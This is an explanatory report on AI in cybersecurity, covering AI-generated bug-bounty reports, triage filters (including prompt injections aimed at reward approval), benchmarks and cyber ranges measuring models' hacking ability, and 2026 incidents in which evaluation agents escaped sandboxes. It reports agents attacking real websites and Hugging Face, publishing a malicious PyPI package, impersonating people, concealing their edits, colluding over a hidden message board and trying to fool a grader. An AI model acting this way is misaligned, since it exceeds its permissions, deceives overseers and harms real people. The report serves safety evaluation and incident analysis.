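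Google had a worse experience and in October suspended its paid bounty for open-source software, which had offered up to $31,337 for a flaw. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google found the vast majority of automated submissions invalid and promised an update in early 2027.

Triagers have more work even where the share of valid reports has risen. HackerOne's third quarter of 2026 was its busiest quarter on record, with 22% more reports than the second quarter and 130% more than a year earlier. Microsoft now receives about 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. At a rate of 24%, about 2,400 of these contain nothing to fix, and an engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that for each one. At the old volume, even the peak rate of 42% would have meant about 420 invalid reports a month.

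### Remedies and their costs

The best defence against invented flaws is to require a working test case, a script the owner can run to reproduce the flaw. Liu and colleagues found that the odds of a report being valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the bug. A report that otherwise had a 25% chance of being valid would then have a chance of about 43%. Using AI to write the report made no such difference. The researchers then submitted 53 bugs they had found with AI, along with reproducible evidence they had checked, and maintainers accepted 37 (70%).

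Someone still has to run each test case, and maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-made ones, compared with 5.1% of others. Running a stranger's code is also risky, so Elastic does it on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes and has almost no network access. Requiring proof will also exclude some real flaws that are hard to trigger on command. Even a working test case doesn't show whether the behavior it triggers matters. Anthropic's scanner sent curl test cases with its 45 findings, and most of the findings were still trivial.

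Stenberg rejected the idea of an entry fee, which would make guessing expensive. International payments and disputes create work, and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. HackerOne has instead required proof of identity for bounty submissions since the third quarter of 2026, which should make it harder for banned reporters to return under a new name. It still accepts reports to unpaid disclosure programmes without this check.

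HackerOne also moves researchers with a good record to the front of the queue. This uses scarce attention sensibly, but newcomers wait longer, even those with a serious flaw to report. Private programmes exclude newcomers altogether, and HackerOne found that the surge affected these programmes less than public ones. Ellis, who helped build Bugcrowd's triage queues, accepts such restrictions only as a stopgap, because a flaw is just as dangerous when an unknown person finds it.

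Automatic duplicate checks are becoming more useful because many researchers run similar tools on the same code. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), an open-source maintainer describes triaging 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all AI-written and usually including three to five duplicates. But software may merge two different flaws that look alike. Duplicates can also be worth knowing about, because if three researchers found a flaw in a week, attackers may find it too.

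To deal with trivial flaws, curl has raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Since 26 October it has also asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so volunteers can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws, so researchers still report serious ones privately. A programme that pays for reports could cut its rewards for minor flaws, but it would then receive fewer reports of them.

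AI can do some of the sorting too. HackerOne's agents now handle close to 50% of its reports, closing clear spam and duplicates. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simple decisions. If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it.

Elastic's system uses AI to sort vulnerability reports and costs about $2 a report. One AI analysis assesses whether a realistic attacker would gain anything from the flaw, and another challenges its conclusions. The system rejects roughly 70% of reports at this stage and recommends testing some of the others, but a person makes every final decision. Reports may contain prompt injections meant to make the system approve a reward, so the AI can't contact researchers or close reports.

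Elastic's system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports, but that is less impressive than it sounds. If 80% of reports were invalid, a program that rejected everything would agree with the humans 80% of the time. In a test sample, 68% of the reports the system accepted were valid. Neither figure measures how many valid reports it rejected. Human review should catch some wrongly rejected reports, but Elastic also found that both people and AI tend to adopt a report's own framing. A tired engineer who reads the AI's rejection first may adopt the AI's framing too.

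### When a filter is worth its mistakes

Suppose a company receives 400 reports a month, of which 8% (32) are valid. At 45 minutes each, checking them takes 300 hours. A filter that removes 70% of the reports leaves 120, which take 90 hours. If the filter drops 5% of the valid reports, the company misses 1.6 real flaws a month, or about 19 a year, but about a quarter of the reports that reach its staff are now valid.

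The company saves 210 hours a month, or about 131 hours for each valid report lost. At $100 an hour, the filter saves money if missing a valid report costs the company less than about $13,000 on average. Missing a report of a misleading error page may cost less than that, but missing a flaw that exposes every customer's records would cost more. If one valid report in 20 is critical and the filter is no better at recognizing those, it will drop about one critical report a year.

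Ellis adds that a researcher whose valid report gets rejected may stop reporting, and that the next person to find the flaw may not report it.

This comparison assumes that the company could check all 400 reports without the filter. If its staff have only 150 hours a month, they can read half of them, and 16 valid reports go unread, far more than the filter loses. With these numbers, the filter finds more flaws than reading reports at random whenever the staff have less than 285 hours. Overloaded queues do lose valuable reports, and *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes a case at Apple.

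A company with enough staff should probably use AI to order the queue and let people close the reports. One that is falling behind has a better case for automatic rejection, but it should first measure the filter's errors. Rechecking a few rejected reports won't reveal much, because only about one in 175 is valid. A better test is to run the filter on 200 old reports that staff know to be valid and count how many it rejects. The company can't safely exempt reports marked "critical" from the filter, because people hoping for a large reward mark everything that way.

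Appeals also reduce the number of valid reports lost. If half of the researchers whose reports were wrongly rejected appeal, the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.8 reports a month. If a tenth of those whose reports were correctly rejected also appeal, staff have about 28 more reports to read, which takes 21 hours, a tenth of the 210 hours saved.

### HackerOne's case for human hunters

HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that AI makes human hunters more valuable. Sprague's main argument is that companies relying on the same few models will share the same blind spots, while thousands of independent people start from different ideas. Sprague also notes that HackerOne's researchers earned over $47 million in the first half of 2026, more than 25% above the year before. HackerOne has an obvious interest in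 this conclusion because its business depends on companies continuing to pay for access to those researchers.

The earnings are weak evidence. Some of the money goes to people who use AI heavily, and firms such as XBOW compete for the same rewards. The number of reports also grew faster than payments. TechIntelPro's *HackerOne Introduces h1 Validation to Help Enterprises Manage Surge in AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the growth in reports at 76% over the year to the spring. If that rate held for the whole half-year, the average payment per report fell by more than a quarter.

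The argument about blind spots has better support. The rise in duplicates suggests that similar tools find similar flaws, so they may well miss the same ones. Stenberg wrote in May that AI had found many new flaws in curl but no new kinds of flaw. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which an autonomous agent spent almost 12 hours on a program and missed an unpublished flaw. The test involved only one agent and one flaw, though, and human hunters miss flaws too.

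Sprague's claim is most convincing for flaws in how a business works. Suppose the travel company awards loyalty points when a customer books and forgets to remove them when the customer cancels. No part of the software crashes or breaks a security rule, so a hunter has to work out what the company intended. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague says people still have an advantage with these flaws, but won't predict how long it will last. Sprague also expects routine findings to earn less.

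Outside researchers are not indispensable for finding routine flaws in code. A person working with an AI scanner found the September flaw in curl, and a company can run similar tools on its own code before paying outsiders to do so. It could then save its larger rewards for flaws that the tools missed.

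## Measuring how well a model can hack

An AI scanner that finds a serious flaw in curl for the project's maintainers could find the same flaw for an intruder. Governments, developers and security teams therefore want to know how well a model can attack, regardless of whether its safeguards would block an ordinary customer's request. To test this, evaluators give the model a target to break into, often with its safeguards turned off. The target may be a small puzzle, an old program with a known flaw, a simulated company network, current software, or a live network whose owner has agreed to the test. The later targets in this list are more like what real attackers face, but they cost more to use and their scores are harder to compare.

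### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a hacking exercise in which the player must use a planted weakness to find a hidden string of text. A program can check the answer instantly, so evaluators can run many of these tasks on every new model.

AISI grades its short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the hardest, called expert tasks, require ten or more years of security experience. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

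AISI also measures how long a task can be, in the time it takes a human expert, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, the limit was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's previous estimate was a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year.

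The method stopped working a few months later. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI could not tell whether the model's limit was 13 hours or several weeks.

Even an expert-level task tests only one skill at a time. Each task is also known to contain a planted weakness, whereas a real attacker can't be certain that a target has one. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives three reasons for AISI to build simulated networks instead: such tasks lack realism, have limited complexity and represent security monitoring poorly.

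The difficulty of the puzzles a model can solve is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag tasks, because criminals want easy money. A model that fails the expert puzzles may still be able to rob a badly protected company.

### Known flaws and contamination

Evaluators can also install an old version of real software, with a flaw that its makers have since fixed, and ask the model to attack it. The code is realistic, and evaluators can check the model's findings against the published fix.

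*BountyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recreated 40 flaws in 25 systems, using flaws that had earned real bounties of between $10 and $30,485. It tested separately whether agents could find a flaw, exploit one they had been told about, and repair it. The best agent exploited 67.5% of the flaws, but the best detection rate was only 12.5%. Today's models are far better, so these scores are outdated. Testing the abilities separately is still useful, because an agent that can only exploit known flaws mainly threatens owners who are slow to install updates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also treats finding and exploiting flaws as different abilities.

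Testing models on known flaws risks contamination. After a fix, researchers often publish explanations and even working attacks, which may end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the answer instead of working it out.

OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 severe flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

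Contamination may not explain the whole 61-point drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Researchers could check this by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before either was published. If that model also did worse on the new set, difficulty would explain part of the drop. The new set also has only 20 flaws. If they are a random sample of similar flaws, the 95% margin of error on Astra's score is about 21 points either way.

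However, Astra did more than recall published answers. During the new test, it found two zero-days, for which no answers had been published, and used them in an attack. The new test will also become outdated as explanations of its 20 flaws spread, so evaluators have to keep building new versions.

### AISI's first two ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network for rehearsing multi-step attacks. AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model has to map the network, steal login details, move from one machine to the next and figure out how an unfamiliar program works. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

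In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets evaluators see progress long before any model can complete the attack.

Counting steps also helps explain failures. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", involves attacking operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it but got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so the result is very weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

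AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved further along in the model's development. This checkpoint solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 for the older one, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the older one would get three or fewer of those nine about 18% of the time. "Cooling Tower" is better evidence, because no model had finished it before. A buyer who knows only the model's name can't tell which checkpoint a score belongs to.

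Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. They have no security team, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

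| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The designers of earlier ranges left a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy's designers left none, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that experts had reviewed the network's security design. A success is therefore more impressive, because the model has found a way in that the designers missed, but a failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no way in. Two models have now found one, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure does suggest that it is weaker than they are, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it.

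GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows with 95% confidence that its success rate on this range is at least 78% (0.05<sup>1/12</sup>). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median run took almost three times as long. Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that attacking a network and building one are different tasks. A fair comparison would need human attackers on the same range.

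AISI reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability, the top level in the company's safety framework. A model can be rated Critical if it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

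AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with ChatGPT. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, so they could not reach outside systems the way AISI's agents had in another exercise.

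A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. The test therefore measures what an intruder can do inside a network much more than how one gets in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. Real attackers can often get similar access when one employee opens a malicious attachment, which makes the mistake less serious.

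The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. Suppose a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the attacker in any given hour. It would catch a 42.6-hour attack about 99% of the time, a 15.4-hour attack 80% of the time, and a 5.3-hour attack only 43% of the time. These percentages assume that a fast attack is no easier to notice per hour than a slow one, which may be wrong. Still, defenders should care about how fast an attack is as well as whether it succeeds.

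### Current software

FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security firm Irregular, tests models on up-to-date products with no planted flaws and no answer key. The model gets an objective that evaluators can verify. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The next table shows the results by the difficulty Irregular had predicted.

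| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three groups. Human predictions of difficulty evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. The "Elite" label is therefore weak evidence that a challenge is hard for a model, and a model may be able to solve challenges above the Hard group without mastering that group first.

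Solved challenges also differ in how much they would help an attacker. Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database that would let someone with network access run commands on the server. It also broke into the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

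Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI reached a more worrying conclusion from its tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Experts led OpenAI's assessment, so their help, the choice of targets, or both may explain the difference. The zero in Irregular's top group does not guarantee that well-protected products are safe.

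Irregular's other tests help a little in answering the question that Zero Energy left open. On a small set of exercises about evading detection, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Over the same upgrade, success at multi-step attacks rose from 27% to 59%. If this pattern holds more widely, the newest models have become much better at breaking in without becoming better at hiding, and a company that watches its network closely still has a good chance of catching them. But the suite that contained the evasion exercises had only 22 challenges, so this is weak evidence at best.

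When a test uses current software, the evaluator has to report every new flaw to the product's maker and keep the details secret until there is a fix, so outsiders can't check the result before then. Products also change from month to month. Irregular dealt with this by running both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark, but later scores may not be comparable.

The importance of zero-days depends on the attacker. Sanabria sees no sign that opportunistic criminals now use them routinely, since they still succeed with flaws that are years old. For a company like the travel agency, a model's performance on a weak simulated network is probably more relevant than its FrontierCyber score, which matters more to a maker of browsers or databases.

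### Live networks, with permission

In late 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. With the owner's permission, ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, for the study. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. In one configuration it cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional.

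The agents raised more false alarms than the people did and struggled with software that requires clicking through windows and menus. The study compared them with only ten professionals, and ARTEMIS might have ranked several places higher or lower against a different ten. The models in the study are now old, so its results are mostly useful as a baseline for later tests.

A live network contains forgotten machines, forgotten software and odd settings that have built up over years, which a range can't provide. But nobody knows how many flaws the network has, so the evaluator can count the flaws a model finds but can't tell what share of the total they represent. Comparing the model with people partly solves this problem. The network also changes over time, so a later model can't face exactly the same test, and an agent's mistakes could damage systems that people rely on.

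AISI ran a more modest test of this kind on its own cloud systems. The models found settings that weakened security, and AISI fixed them. The clearest results came from the methods that took the most human work, such as building a special test program or having a person guide the model. Findings on a live network therefore often come from both the model and people, and a report should state how much the people contributed.

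### How a harness can change a ranking

A model can't attack anything without software to carry out its commands. This software, called a harness, can give the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple harness passes commands to the target and returns the output. A better one also records passwords the model has found, reminds it of the goal and makes it try again after a failure.

The consulting firm Booz Allen introduced its Cyber Weapon Index in September 2026. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how 18 models each controlled an attacking machine and issued one command at a time, with no tool menu or other support. One score measured how well a model found flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code, and another measured how far it got through an intrusion. The index is the average of the two scores.

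In Booz Allen's AI threat ranking, Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then put Claude Sonnet in an attack harness, where the model rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* concluded that this result undermined the whole ranking.

Retries can help explain such a large jump. If a model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attack, it will finish only 19% of its runs (0.95<sup>32</sup>). If a harness lets the same model retry each failed step once, its chance per step rises to 99.75%, and it will finish 92% of its runs. Real steps aren't independent, and some failures can't be undone, but small improvements in recovery still have a large effect on long attacks.

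The same thing happened in the university study, where agents with other harnesses did worse than most of the professionals. Testing models without a harness, as Booz Allen did, is a fair way to compare the models themselves, but a defender will face the model and the harness together. Booz Allen has not tested Chinese or open-weight models with harnesses designed for them, so those models may be more dangerous than their ranks indicate.

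Averaging the two scores also hides differences between models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored 38 overall. Muse Spark scored only 20 for finding flaws but went as far as taking control of the network. Kimi K3 scored 38 on both parts and got no further than moving between machines. Someone who defends an office network therefore has more reason to fear Muse Spark, while a software maker has more reason to fear Kimi K3.

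Booz Allen scored the intrusions from network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, not from what the models claimed. This is good practice because a model's report can be wrong. A model may run a command to create an administrator account, see no error message and report success, even though the server refused. The server's log records whether the account exists. A model may also invent a result, as has happened in many worthless bug reports. Logs can also show whether the model took a shortcut, such as reading a password that an evaluator had left exposed, and how many alarms it set off.

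Even carefully scored results can be reported unclearly. Booz Allen reported that all nine leading models it accessed through their developers' services scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw, but also that Anthropic's best models identified the flaw. The Next Web pointed out that the firm never reconciles these statements. It also noted that Booz Allen launched a product for disrupting AI attackers alongside the index, so the firm benefits if readers are alarmed.

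These rankings go out of date quickly. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had extended the index to 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. It took full control of the test network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login, something only Mythos could do in September.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor how people use it, ban an abusive account or withdraw it, and users can often train away its refusals. Once such a model can carry out an attack, the safeguards described earlier offer very little protection. Defenders therefore have a practical reason to track how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

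In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months. It had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks it matched closed models from February, and on the ranges it matched one from November 2025. AISI trusts the comparison on ranges less because it has only a few of them.

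The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker can buy about 70 of its runs for the price of one Opus run. It sometimes refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

Booz Allen's October update suggests that Chinese models have continued to gain on American ones. GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, entered the index in seventh place. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks, while the highest Chinese score in September was 47. The best American model scored 86, and American models kept a clear lead in finding new flaws.

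OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could match it between about March and June 2027. This is a rough guess. AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent large jumps by closed ones. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap in July may have been slightly smaller than AISI measured.

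### A checklist for reading a score

Before relying on any claim about how well a model can hack, a reader should be able to answer these questions.

- *What access did the model have?* Find out which version the evaluators tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether it started with a login or a place inside the network. Check how they counted refusals as well. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused Booz Allen's attack requests where the firm lacked special access, and a refusal doesn't show that a model is unable to attack. OpenAI's results for Astra on the fresh ExploitBench reflect a special level of access for defenders, which ordinary customers don't get.

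- *What was the budget?* AISI limits its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million on its ranges, where recent models were still improving when they reached the limit. GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of the longest short tasks under the lower limit, but solved it every time without one. A failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. The harness belongs under this heading too, since a better one can have the same effect as a larger budget.

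- *How many attempts did it get?* Astra's average success rate on Irregular's attacks of many steps was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. A model that solves a range in three runs out of ten has a 66% chance of at least one success in three independent runs. That is the right figure for an attacker who can start again unnoticed. If the first failure would alert the defenders, the 30% is closer to the truth.

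- *Was anyone defending?* Automatic controls, a team that responds to alarms, and a penalty for noisy behaviour are separate things, and a range may have one without the others. If nobody was watching, the score shows whether the model could find a path through the network, but not whether it would have had time to use it.

- *Could the model have seen the answers?* Compare the date on which the flaws became public with the date on which the model's training ended. If the flaws are older, look for a second result on newer ones, and for some evidence that the two sets are equally difficult. A private range is safer than a public one, but only until someone publishes a solution.

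## Keeping a hacking test from reaching real systems

Testing a model's hacking ability puts real systems at risk. A model with its safeguards off may work for hours or days with little supervision, and it may attack anything it can reach outside the test. The sandbox that isolates the model is also software, so a model that is better at hacking is more likely to break out of it.

In July 2026, AISI, Irregular and OpenAI all learned that agents in their hacking tests had acted against real people or companies. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, lists similar cases at Meta and with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

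### AISI: a test with open internet access

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' hacking classifiers. Each agent ran on a virtual machine that isolated it from AISI's other systems.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the test's limits. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are weak evidence about which model is riskier because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

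In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several people, and posed as them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model reused an access token another agent had left in public and put attack files on a server that outsiders could reach, though there is no evidence that anyone's system fetched them.

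On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the agents had been acting outside the test's limits since 25 July, and AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran.

AISI found no resulting harm, mostly because people were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives any test internet access. It is also adding tighter network controls to its ranges, along with live monitoring that can block an action.

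### Irregular: a fictional company with a real website

Irregular runs capture-the-flag tasks for several AI developers. In the tests that went wrong, the model was in a simulation without internet access, according to the prompt, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what three of Anthropic's models did in these tests.

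In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target. The fictional company shared its name with a real website, so the model attacked that site instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had checked the name against existing companies but missed this little-known domain. OpenAI's models attacked the same website in their own tests.

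Mythos 5 affected more systems. Inside the simulation, it found instructions for new staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It then published a malicious package with that name on PyPI, the real public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's network.

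An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It later identified the application as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Nobody noticed these attacks at the time. The earliest date from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until 24 July, after it began checking old transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the attacks either. PyPI's security system had removed the malicious package, which limited that attack.

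Irregular argues that the problem was hard to spot because the logs of any hacking test are full of suspicious activity. It was also rare. Anthropic found it in 6 of 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding an affected run. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day its review began. Irregular shut down the affected test and now plans to recheck invented names before each run and have people review more of what models do.

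### OpenAI: agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandbox before they could attack anyone. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to capture a hidden string. The sandbox blocked direct internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared package store, which ran JFrog's Artifactory software.

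In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found they could leave messages in the package store. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

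Many of these agents had impossible tasks, so they worked together on ways to fool the automatic grader. They had already found a way to calculate the hidden strings, but they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this check worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

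OpenAI found that on 8 July agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. JFrog has since fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026). Two days later, an agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their passwords and keys, then ran commands on those servers. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

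The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. The day before, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which agents were also attacking. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

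OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and found that agents had reached the internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the package store, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked that route and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again within about a day.

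California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The warnings, and especially the decision not to stop the test in June, support that argument. In OpenAI's favour, it fixed the flaw it knew about, and the agents escaped in July through a different one. The company also says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

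OpenAI has since restricted outbound traffic from its research systems and expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a new attack would be harder to recognise than one OpenAI already knows about.

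### How Hugging Face handled the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it flagged the attack by connecting several signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Detection was still slow, and the agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours after they first extracted secrets from a server. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, explains that several tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority. Most of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

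The company closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also reported the attack to the police, not yet knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

Staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attacker had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. The analysis took hours instead of days. A simple search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded the rest.

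Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed five datasets of solutions to hacking benchmarks. It found no changes to customers' models or to its published software. An ordinary configuration mistake had made the attack much worse by giving a shared account administrator rights over several groups of servers.

### What made the agents attack real systems

| | AISI | Irregular | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
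| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake | Blocked, but agents broke out |
| Problem with the task | Some prompts misconfigured | Simulated target sometimes hard to reach | 198 of 898 tasks never solved |
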